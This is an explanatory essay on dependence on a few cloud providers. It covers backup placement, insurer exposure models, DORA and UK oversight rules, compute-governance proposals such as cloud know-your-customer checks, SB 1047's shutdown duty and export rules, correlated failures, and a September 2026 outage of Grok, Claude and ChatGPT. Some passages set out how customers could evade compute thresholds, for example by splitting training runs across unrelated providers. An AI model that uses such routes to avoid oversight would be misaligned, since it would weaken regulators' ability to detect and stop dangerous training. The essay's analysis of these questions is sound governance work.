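A backup is useful only if whatever destroys the original can't reach it. Distance protects a copy from fire but not from a deletion command, which reaches every copy under the same subscription. The table applies this to four places where a firm might keep its backup.

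| Where the backup is | Fire at the main site | Deletion of the private cloud | Provider cuts off the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | Lost | Survives if it is outside the private cloud | Out of reach |
| Second site, same private cloud | Survives | Lost | Out of reach |
| Same provider's separate storage service | Survives if it is in another building | Survives | Out of reach |
| Another provider | Survives if it is in another building | Survives | Still available |

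If an AI developer stores copies of its checkpoints in three regions, a fire in one region would leave the other two copies intact. But a mistaken command could still delete all three if a single account controls them.

UniSuper's data survived, but its service stopped for more than a week. On 6 May 2024 its chief executive expected restoration to begin that Thursday, DatacenterDynamics reported, and the fund came back online only on 15 May, according to TechSpot. FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage* reported that the fund did not appear to have a complete standby system ready to run elsewhere. ESMA's finding that a second cloud removes most of the extra risk is based on a model in which firms can switch instantly, so a firm with only a copy of its data elsewhere would get much less of that benefit.

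The deletion affected only one Google Cloud customer. Failures of this kind support the case for large clouds, because they do no more damage than a failure in a firm's own machine room.

### How an insurer measures its dependence on clouds

An insurer that covers cloud outages has to worry about failures that stop many customers at once. Lopez and Nkameni measure its exposure to each cloud by the turnover that depends on that cloud. If τᵢ is the annual turnover of firm i, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its cloud-dependent business that runs on cloud j, the insurer's exposure to cloud j is

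w̄ⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ τᵢ.

If a firm with a turnover of €10 million relies on one cloud for 70% of its business and another for 30%, it adds €7 million to the first cloud's total and €3 million to the second's.

In ordinary times, outages produce isolated claims, and the insurer wants its total losses to vary as little as possible. The stress scenario assumes that every client of one cloud loses service at the same moment and for the same length of time. Lopez and Nkameni combine the two concerns and look for the set of exposures that minimises

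½ w̄ᵀΣw̄ + λmᵀw̄,

while still bringing in a chosen level of expected claims, and therefore of premiums. The first term is half the variance of losses in ordinary times, with the matrix Σ recording how strongly losses from different clouds move together. The second takes the loss from a complete failure of each cloud in turn and adds these losses up. The insurer chooses λ according to how much it fears such a failure.

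The second term is a poor measure of concentration. If all cloud failures were equally costly, the sum would be the same whether the insurer's customers were spread over five clouds or crowded onto one. Only the first term would favour spreading them out. The largest loss any single cloud could cause would be a better measure.

In a worked example with 5,000 invented small and medium-sized firms and five clouds, the least reliable cloud usually gets the largest share of the insurer's business. Premiums in the model rise with expected losses, so the insurer earns more from a cloud that fails often. The best portfolio for an insurer may therefore be a bad guide to which clouds its customers should use.

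The model is more useful for estimating the value of a backup. It assumes that a firm loses its full daily amount until the backup starts, and between 30% and 50% of that amount afterwards. Once the cloud returns, the losses fade gradually. If an outage lasts four days, the backup starts after two and removes 60% of the loss, and the firm needs two more days to recover, it loses the equivalent of 3.2 full days. Without the backup, it would lose five.

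Many backups start too late to help. In the main example, the average outage lasts two days, a backup takes an average of 2.1 days to start, and a fifth of firms never get one running. If the chance of recovery is the same at every moment, the backup starts before the cloud returns in about 39% of outages. These inputs are assumptions, based partly on a 2018 report by Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

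Lopez and Nkameni call their stress scenario very conservative, since a real outage would probably spare some of a cloud's clients. But the scenario is too mild in one respect, because it assumes only one cloud fails at a time and so leaves out a hidden dependency that could stop several together.

### What supervisors may demand

A bank can inspect its own machine room, but it may have little chance to inspect the software that separates its data from other customers' in a cloud. The Financial Stability Board points out that it may also be hard to test how the provider would respond to an emergency. The EU and Britain have responded by letting financial supervisors deal directly with important suppliers.

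The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their computer systems, report incidents and manage the risks from their suppliers. It also lets the EU's financial supervisors designate suppliers as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

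Supervisors may demand information from a designated company, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A company that obstructs them faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. Supervisors can't force a company to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national authorities can tell banks to stop using its service.

In Britain, a 2023 law created the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or public confidence in it. Regulators may then set rules for the supplier, demand information and direct it to act. They published their rules in November 2024, but in July 2026 *The AI Resilience Gap* still described the designation of major cloud and AI providers as something commentators expected.

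Both regimes aim to keep financial services running. British firms, for example, must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. A supervisor who asks a cloud provider about its recovery plans wants to know when customers could make payments again, not whether an AI developer could still shut down a model on the same cloud.

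### Bringing AI suppliers under the same rules

AI systems that support important financial services already fall under these rules, but *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that many firms don't treat them that way. A bank may check that a model is accurate and fair without asking how it would cope if the model became unavailable. The paper proposes that firms list the AI behind each important service, then judge how much harm losing that AI would do and how easily they could replace it.

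A bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model, and then scraps the rules, has nothing to fall back on. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service but keeps a staffed call centre has a fallback, which it loses if it cuts the staff to save money. The paper argues that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control", and recommends that firms rehearse working without the AI.

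*The AI Resilience Gap* also recommends limits on wrong answers as well as on downtime. A model can keep responding on time while its answers get worse, and a monitor that checks only whether the service is up will miss this. If several of a firm's services rely on the same AI developer, the firm should assess them together and treat the developer as a possible critical third party, even if no single use is critical.

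The proposal relies on invented examples, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces failures. It would also be hard to apply to a model that a bank uses over the internet, because the developer may change the model without notice and the bank can't inspect its internals.

### Supervision leaves the concentration in place

After a supervisor designates a cloud, the same banks still depend on it, and official oversight might even reassure more banks into joining. Defenders can reply that concentration does harm only when a shared supplier fails, and that supervisors can press suppliers to fail less often and recover faster. Supervisors can also map which firms depend on which suppliers, provided they can hire enough of the scarce experts who understand these systems.

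But making clouds more reliable would not be enough under ESMA's assumptions, because no inspection programme is likely to bring them as close to perfect as its model requires. Supervisors could do more good by making customers keep working standby services than by making each cloud slightly more reliable.

This remedy suits banks better than AI developers, which can't keep a second giant training cluster idle in case the first one fails. The rules cover financial firms and their suppliers, so they don't require AI developers to have one. A developer that rents from AWS benefits only from the improvements AWS makes for all its customers.

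The systems that cancel keys and block accounts are far smaller than the models they control access to. A developer could keep a standby copy of these systems on another cloud, at a cost closer to what a bank pays for its standby, and practice switching to it before it is needed.

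## The view that having few providers makes AI easier to govern and to stop

Some AI policy researchers see dependence on a few clouds as an opportunity, while bank supervisors treat it as a danger to manage. A government can more easily learn who is training a powerful model, or stop them, if nearly all the suitable machines belong to a few companies that it can find and regulate.

### Why computing power is easier to control than software

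*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of this argument. Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. The paper argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because outsiders can detect it, owners can withhold it, anyone can measure it, and few companies supply it.

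A data centre for frontier training is hard to hide because it can cover several football fields and needs building permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. But some could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and satellite images don't show which models a data centre is training.

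Whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Even a hacker who breaks in loses access once the owner notices. But nobody can take back an algorithm once it is published. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.

Chips are also easy to count, and each type has a known speed. Their supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML produces. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU design market, and a few large cloud providers dominated the rental business.

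Sastry and colleagues want governments to control the training of models as well as their use. They think that regulating only the use of finished models, as governments do with most products, would miss the worst dangers. A single copy of a model needs little computing power to run, so nobody can reliably find every copy, and a thief who steals the weights can ignore the rules. For the same reason, controls on training are much better at stopping a huge training run than a stolen copy on a single server.

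The proposals range from a registry of AI chips to systems that require several parties to approve a risky training run. The authors disagree about which would be desirable. They warn that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

Since early 2024, the five largest American owners of AI computing power have increased their share of it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each spread their work over more providers. An order to stop everything OpenAI runs would now have to reach at least five companies, which is still a small number.

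The argument depends on having few owners, but they don't have to put all their machines in one place or run them through one login system. If a country had five large providers, each with many well-separated sites, regulators could get most of the benefit with less risk of a joint failure.

### Checking customers as banks do

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already described how part of this might work. Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim propose similar duties for American companies that rent out AI chips, and perhaps for those that use large numbers of their own.

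The provider would keep a running total of the operations (single additions or multiplications) that each customer's chips had performed. It could calculate this from the chip-hours it already records for billing, without looking at the customer's code or data. The scheme would apply to customers whose total reached the amount used to train a leading model, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of customers were that large, and they could afford the administrative cost. The government would review the threshold regularly.

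For each of these customers, the provider would collect registration documents, the names of directors, and the home address and identity number of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. It would check these against government registries and ask what the customer wanted the computing for. It would then watch for changes in use, such as signs that a customer who had asked for machines to serve a model was training one instead.

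The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include a place on an American sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. Reporting such requests would give the government early notice of a possible jump in capabilities.

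Companies on the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations under trade restrictions, would need a licence to go above the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access, and the regulator could order a provider to pause or end its service to anyone who broke the rules.

Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what outsiders estimate it took to train GPT-4, and an unchecked customer rents 10,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reaches the threshold after 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on about days 29 and 46. If the provider waited until day 58 to act, the customer could already have downloaded a model of the size the scheme is meant to catch.

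Egan and Heim expect such cases to be rare. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order in advance. Most customers will also use far less or far more than the threshold.

Reporting rules may have little effect until they are enforced, as happened in banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. The penalty also led customers to try harder to avoid being reported.

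### What a cloud can see of its customers' work

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect customers' models from theft, keep records of who uses how much computing, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

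The last two roles depend on what a provider can see. The table follows Heim and colleagues' account, which draws on privacy policies and interviews with providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
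| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training or serving | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | The same, more precisely | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Which model it is and how the customer trained it | No need, as the provider can't look |

Billing records alone can show that many customers rent too few chips for a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the chips averaged 34% of their peak speed. The chip's published peak speed implies about 38,000 at the same percentage. By either figure, a customer renting 2,000 H100s has far too few for such a run.

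Frontier training also has a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging results in regular ways, and sending little to the outside internet. Researchers trained software on data about this kind of activity to tell ten kinds of AI model apart, and it was right 95% of the time. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where the work is more varied and some customers may be disguising theirs. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

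A provider's inability to see a customer's model matters most when somebody wants to stop that model. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. But Heim and colleagues also judged that providers could not yet cut off a particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data. If a developer ran one dangerous model and nine harmless ones from the same account, the provider would have to stop all ten or ask the developer which machines to turn off.

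Platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which Heim and colleagues leave out of their main discussion, don't have this problem. Amazon runs the models on Bedrock and knows which one is answering each request, so it could withdraw one model and leave the others running.

Some newer chips have a protected area that may eventually also let customers on rented machines prove one fact, such as that they ran a particular safety test, without revealing their code or data. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

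All of this assumes that the provider is willing to check. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, so no outside provider can watch it. Amazon has a financial stake in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. Heim and colleagues think providers and developers with such close ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licences for providers. Another regulator would then have to oversee the cloud providers, which weakens the claim that they make regulation simple.

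### Attempts to write this into law

President Biden's executive order on AI adopted some of these ideas in October 2023. It required companies to report very large computing clusters and directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, with three main parts according to the National Law Review. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to identify their customers, the department could restrict access for certain foreign users, and providers would have to report foreign customers training large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues note that the power to cut off access covered only foreign customers or places linked to malicious hacking. The government couldn't have used it to stop a dangerous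 training run by an American developer.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposal on identifying customers didn't lapse automatically, because it also rested on an order from Trump's first term, but it seems to have stalled. Its entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let clouds report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A bill to permit voluntary reports suggests that clouds still had no general duty to report.

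California came closer to requiring an off switch. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

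The bill would have required operators to have this capability, but it didn't say when they had to use it. The requirement covered all of a customer's resources, so operators wouldn't have needed to see which model was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but places no shutdown duty on cluster operators.

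Other American rules make customer checks a condition of exporting chips. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers of certain advanced chips to screen the people who use them remotely. Exporters must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

But a Chinese company could still rent chips in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. The bureau decided that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014.

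The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed the gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use.

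A significant amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the limit could still change.

The rule has much in common with Egan and Heim's scheme, including a threshold, checks on ownership and the power to withhold computing. But it has the narrower purpose of keeping advanced computing from companies in rival countries, and it does not restrict an American developer training a dangerous model in an American data centre. In late 2026, no American law gave cloud providers a general duty to be able to shut down a frontier model.

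### Moving abroad or to a smaller provider

Customers who want to avoid checks can look for a provider that doesn't carry them out. While American rules blocked sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but allowed them to rent the chips abroad, some providers could make money by offering those rentals. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed of Singapore is suspected of selling such access.

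Egan and Heim had noticed this gap in 2023, but they opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies. A provider can end a rental at any time and knows how much the customer is using, whereas a chip shipped to China cannot be recalled. They worried that a ban would push Chinese companies towards other countries' clouds or their own chips. They also expected checks by the United States alone to drive some customers towards countries with looser rules, so they wanted an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards. If diplomacy failed, the United States could threaten to withhold chips.

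The November 2026 rule relies more on threats than on diplomacy. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they can buy. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule is a few weeks old, so no evidence yet shows whether it works.

The earlier trade in remote access supports both sides. It suggests that customers switch routes when one is restricted. But those customers still wanted American-designed chips, which gave Washington a way to pursue them. Chinese companies also own so little of the world's AI computing power that they would have trouble replacing much of what they rent.

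Smaller providers pose a more serious problem for the argument. Few companies can supply 100,000 chips in one place, so a frontier developer has few providers to choose from. But 760 H100s cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which far more companies can afford. A regulator can get to know ten large providers, but it would struggle to inspect every small one in every country. Concentration therefore helps regulators much more with the largest training runs than with clusters near the new American limit.

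### Spreading a training run over several sites

Criminals sometimes split a large bank deposit into small ones to stay below the reporting limit. An AI developer could split a training run in the same way, training for a month with one provider, then copying the latest checkpoint to another and continuing there. If it used three providers in turn, each would see only a third of the run's operations.

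Heim and colleagues would catch this by measuring the speed of computing as well as the total amount. A developer that uses three providers one after another still needs a huge cluster at each, and each provider can see the size of its own cluster.

Splitting a training run across all three providers is harder to catch, because the cluster at each can be a third of the size. Slow connections make this kind of training harder, as SpaceX found with Colossus 1. But Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres in 2023, and in May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines around the world to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. The technique is improving, but these examples don't show that a developer could secretly train a frontier model across unrelated providers.

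The November 2026 rule adds together computing from "linked data centers", which means sites networked to work as a unified whole. This should stop a company from getting under the limit by dividing a large cluster among several of its own buildings. The rule is less useful if a customer rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated companies, because each company sees a customer below the limit.

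Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about their customers. Cryptographic methods would let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. American competition law may restrict this kind of cooperation between rivals, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance and perhaps legislation. Such cooperation is easier to organise when there are fewer providers.

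### Getting the same model from less computing

A threshold set in operations becomes less useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when Biden signed his order would have taken only about 10²⁵ by early 2026, well below the order's reporting threshold. The estimate is rough, and the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14 months.

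One example is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. It performed about as well as leading American models, and DeepSeek reported training it in 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The model's size and training data imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order and in SB 1047.

Egan and Heim expected such gains and wanted the government to be able to lower the threshold. Efficiency gains also weaken a limit on cluster size less than one on total operations. DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours would take about five months on 760 chips, just under the new American limit. Anyone trying to train that model much faster would exceed the limit. But another tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the five months to about two weeks, and the government would have to lower the limit again. Each reduction adds more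 customers with harmless purposes and more small providers to supervise.

Defenders can also reply that efficiency helps the largest developers too. Heim and colleagues expect new and possibly dangerous capabilities to appear first in models that take a great deal of computing. The leading developers seem to agree that size still matters, since they keep contracting for more capacity. If the largest models reach dangerous capabilities first, controls on computing give governments some warning before smaller developers can follow. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, governments would have a little over two years before it fell to a tenth of the original amount.

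Controls on large-scale computing would give no such warning about specialised models that can be trained with little computing power. Egan and Heim mention existing models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons and were much cheaper to train. They would leave these to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would send the government too many reports about ordinary customers.

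## Do rival clouds fail separately?

A standby on a second cloud helps only if the second cloud is still working when the first one fails. Two clouds in the same city might fail together because they draw power from the same grid, and even clouds on different continents might run the same faulty software. In ESMA's model, a second cloud removed most of the extra risk of outsourcing because the model's clouds failed independently.

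Published reliability targets don't show whether rival clouds fail separately. Two clouds could each meet a target of 99.99% every year and still have all their outages on the same days.

### How a few shared failures spoil a backup

Suppose each of two clouds is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, the probability that both are down at any given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about 32 seconds a year.

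Engineers who assess nuclear reactors faced a similar problem in the 1970s, because a spare cooling pump is useless if one flood ruins both pumps. They developed the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable all the parts together. The remaining failures are independent. If Q is the probability that one cloud is down, the probability that both are down is roughly

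βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The term βQ covers the shared causes, and the squared term covers two unrelated failures that happen to overlap. With Q at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the shared causes contribute 0.0001 and the unrelated failures 0.00000081. The total is about one in 10,000, about a hundred times the probability for independent clouds.

| Share of failures common to both clouds (β) | Chance that both are down | Time per year |
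|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |

A backup can therefore reduce downtime by a factor of at most 1/β. If a tenth of failures are shared, the second cloud cuts downtime about tenfold, which is still worth having. A third cloud would save only about 26 seconds more a year if the same causes disabled it too.

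β is hard to estimate for clouds. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from decades of records on similar pumps and valves, but there are only a few large clouds and few joint failures to count. The value also depends on the pair, since two zones of one cloud probably have more in common than two clouds owned by different companies. The model leaves out failures that spread, as when one service goes down and its users switch to another and overload it.

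### Suppliers that the customer can't see

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) argued that customers may be unable to tell whether their backups are independent. In its example, an application keeps copies of its data with two storage companies, A and B. Each has several sites with separate network connections, but both buy those connections from the same network company, C, and neither tells its customers. If C has a disaster, makes a mistake or has a dispute with another network, the application loses both copies at once.

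The beta-factor numbers fit this example. Suppose C is down with probability 0.0001, and each storage company is down from its own faults with probability 0.0009. Each company is then down about one time in a thousand, and both are down together about one time in 10,000, because both depend on C. A customer who assumes the two fail independently would expect to lose both only one time in a million.

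Ford blamed commercial secrecy, because companies don't like to reveal their suppliers. Ford also expected clouds to resell and repackage one another's capacity, as banks had done with mortgages before 2008, until nobody could see which services would fail together. AI computing has moved some way in that direction. SpaceX rents machines to Anthropic and Google, and Google also rents machines to Anthropic. A customer who buys Claude as a backup for Grok can't easily find out whether both run in the same building.

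Ford also worried that automatic controls could interfere with each other. Suppose an application checks its two rented machines every minute and moves work away from the busier one. The company that owns the machines also checks them every minute, speeding up busy machines and slowing down idle ones to save power. Each control works well alone, but together they overcorrect, and the work swings back and forth until the system has lost half its capacity. Ford called both examples contrived and the paper speculative, since there was little evidence at the time that such failures would matter.

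The paper suggested mapping the dependencies to address this. Parts of the map joined by AND must all work. For example, storage company A needs its own machines AND network company C. Where parts are joined by OR, any one is enough, so an application that needs A OR B can run on either. If the map also gives each part's failure rate, an auditor can calculate how reliable the whole system is, including the effect of C. Ford thought companies might show their maps to a trusted outsider, much as manufacturers send electrical goods to Underwriters Laboratories for safety testing.

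Zhai, Chen and colleagues, including Ford, built a tool of this kind in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (2014). It lists the network equipment, hardware and software that each service depends on, then looks for small sets of parts whose joint failure would stop everything. A set with only one member, such as C, is a single point of failure.

Rival clouds may refuse to show their lists to anyone, so the tool can also use a cryptographic method that reveals how many parts two companies have in common without revealing which. If each company lists 100 parts and 20 appear on both lists, the lists contain 180 different parts, and the overlap is 20/180, or about 11%. A customer could compare several pairs of clouds and choose the pair with the smallest overlap. But the overlap is only a rough guide to β, because a shared login system matters far more than a shared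 brand of cable. A company could also leave parts off its list.

Audits across rival clouds do not appear to be routine. The nearest equivalent is the EU's DORA, which requires banks to keep registers of their technology suppliers and important subcontractors. The registers list companies and contracts, so they could show that two clouds use the same network company but would not show that they share a piece of software. When three AI services failed on one morning in September 2026, journalists had to check public status pages to look for a common supplier.

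### The morning of 3 September 2026

Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all failed for some users that Thursday. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages were common but losing all three at once was unusual.

The timeline below combines several records. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduce the updates that Anthropic and OpenAI posted. The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and WIRED obtained OpenAI's times for its routing error. Android Authority reported when users began complaining about Grok, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage. California was seven hours behind UTC.

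| Time (UTC) | Service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 13:00 | Grok | Users start reporting failures |
| 13:23 | Claude | Errors rise on several models |
| 13:30 | Grok | SpaceXAI's logged start of the outage |
| 13:41 | Claude | Anthropic announces that it has found the cause |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT and Codex | A routing error begins |
| 15:17 | ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 15:25 | Claude | Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have raised error rates |
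| 15:50 | ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI announces that it has applied a mitigation |
| 16:16 | Claude | The errors end |
| 16:55 | ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI closes the incident |
| 17:07 | Grok | Service returns |

It is unclear whether Grok or Claude failed first. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although the times it gives put Claude's failure seven minutes earlier. Users were complaining about Grok before either company logged a problem. Companies take time to notice a fault, so a gap of a few minutes between status pages is weak evidence of which service failed first.

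It is also unclear when OpenAI's problems ended. The fix came at 15:17, but OpenAI's status page lists the mitigation more than half an hour later, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a second period of errors. All three services were therefore failing at the same time for between 34 minutes and an hour and a half.

Customers who paid for two of the services had trouble with both. Duke University's IT office was already dealing with an OpenAI failure when it reported at 15:29 UTC that Claude was having problems too (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026).

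The companies gave different explanations. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", as quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). It didn't disclose the cause of that outage. Anthropic described an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside supplier. OpenAI blamed the routing error and, according to its status page, later published a write-up of the incident.

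The outages may have overlapped because the services shared a site, because users of a failed service overloaded its rivals, or by coincidence. The explanation could differ from one pair of services to another.

### Did the Memphis failure also stop Claude?

Anthropic was renting machines in Memphis, as Constantin reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). The two services began to fail within half an hour of each other, and SpaceXAI's apology shows that the outage affected at least one paying customer. But SpaceXAI did not name the customer, and Anthropic did not tell Engadget whether its trouble had started in Memphis.

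If Anthropic had taken over all of Colossus 1 by September, as its deal provides, a fault in that building alone would have left Grok running. In that case, the failure must have hit either Colossus 2, which the two companies share, or something that serves more than one site, such as a network or control system, but SpaceXAI didn't say which.

The details of Claude's failure fit the loss of one site among several. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that users received "529 Overloaded" errors, which mean a service has more requests than it can handle. If Memphis had been answering a fifth of Claude's requests, Anthropic's other sites would suddenly have had to handle 25% more, and some requests would have failed while others got through. Anthropic listed seven affected models, all from its Mythos, Fable and Opus families, while its Sonnet models mostly kept working.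 Losing a site that served only some of the models could produce this pattern.

Anthropic also found the cause within about 20 minutes but needed another two and a half hours to end the errors. That would make sense if its engineers were moving work to other providers, and Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok. But a fault in Anthropic's own systems could have taken just as long to repair, so the timing is weak evidence that they moved work.

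Grok and Claude most likely failed together because they shared a site. If so, one AI developer was hosting the other's service, and the provider Anthropic added would have given it both more computing power and a new way to fail alongside a competitor.

There is no similar reason to think OpenAI lost machines in Memphis. Its main hosts are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and its trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's.

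### Surges and coincidences

When a popular service fails, many of its users try a rival. Suppose one service handles 60 of every 100 requests in the market and a rival handles 20. If users send a quarter of the first service's requests to the rival instead, it gets another 15, an increase of 75%. Few companies keep enough idle AI chips to handle that increase, so the rival can fail even if it shares no building, supplier or software with the first service.

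The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) suggests that such a cascade might explain part of what happened on 3 September. Claude's overload errors would fit, but a surge of Grok users would have had to build up in about 20 minutes. ChatGPT failed later, which leaves more time for a surge, but OpenAI attributed that failure to routing. Heavy traffic could have exposed the routing error, or engineers could have made it while trying to spread the load, though OpenAI mentioned neither in its public statements that day.

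An earlier set of overlapping outages looks more like the result of a surge in users. In June 2024, ChatGPT, the largest service, failed for almost three hours, while Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, had shorter outages, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). A rush of users would produce this pattern, but so would a common network fault if the smaller companies repaired their side faster.

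Invented but plausible figures give a rough idea of how often outages would overlap by chance. Suppose that over 90 days ChatGPT is down for eight hours, Claude for 13 and Grok for ten. If a typical outage lasts two hours, ChatGPT has four outages, Claude six or seven and Grok five. If these happened at random times, ChatGPT and Claude would be down together about once in five years, and all three about once in 700 years.

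Coincidence is more plausible than that calculation suggests if a problem in Memphis caused both the Grok and Claude outages. ChatGPT then only had to fail at some point during a period of less than four hours. With the assumed four outages in 90 days, the chance of that is about 1%. Outages are probably more common in American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are changing things. This could raise the chance to 3% or 4%, and events that unlikely still happen now and then.

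Such coincidences should also become more common if AI services fail more often. If two services each fail twice as often, their outages overlap by chance four times as often. Ookla, which owns the outage tracker Downdetector, counted 51 days of severe disruption across six AI and cloud services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six days a year earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

The best explanation for the 3 September outages is therefore a problem at a site shared by Grok and Claude and a separate fault at OpenAI, perhaps made worse by users arriving from the other two. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no Gemini incident that day, and the reports may have come from only a few users. A link to Memphis is conceivable, because Google was also renting computing from SpaceX by November.

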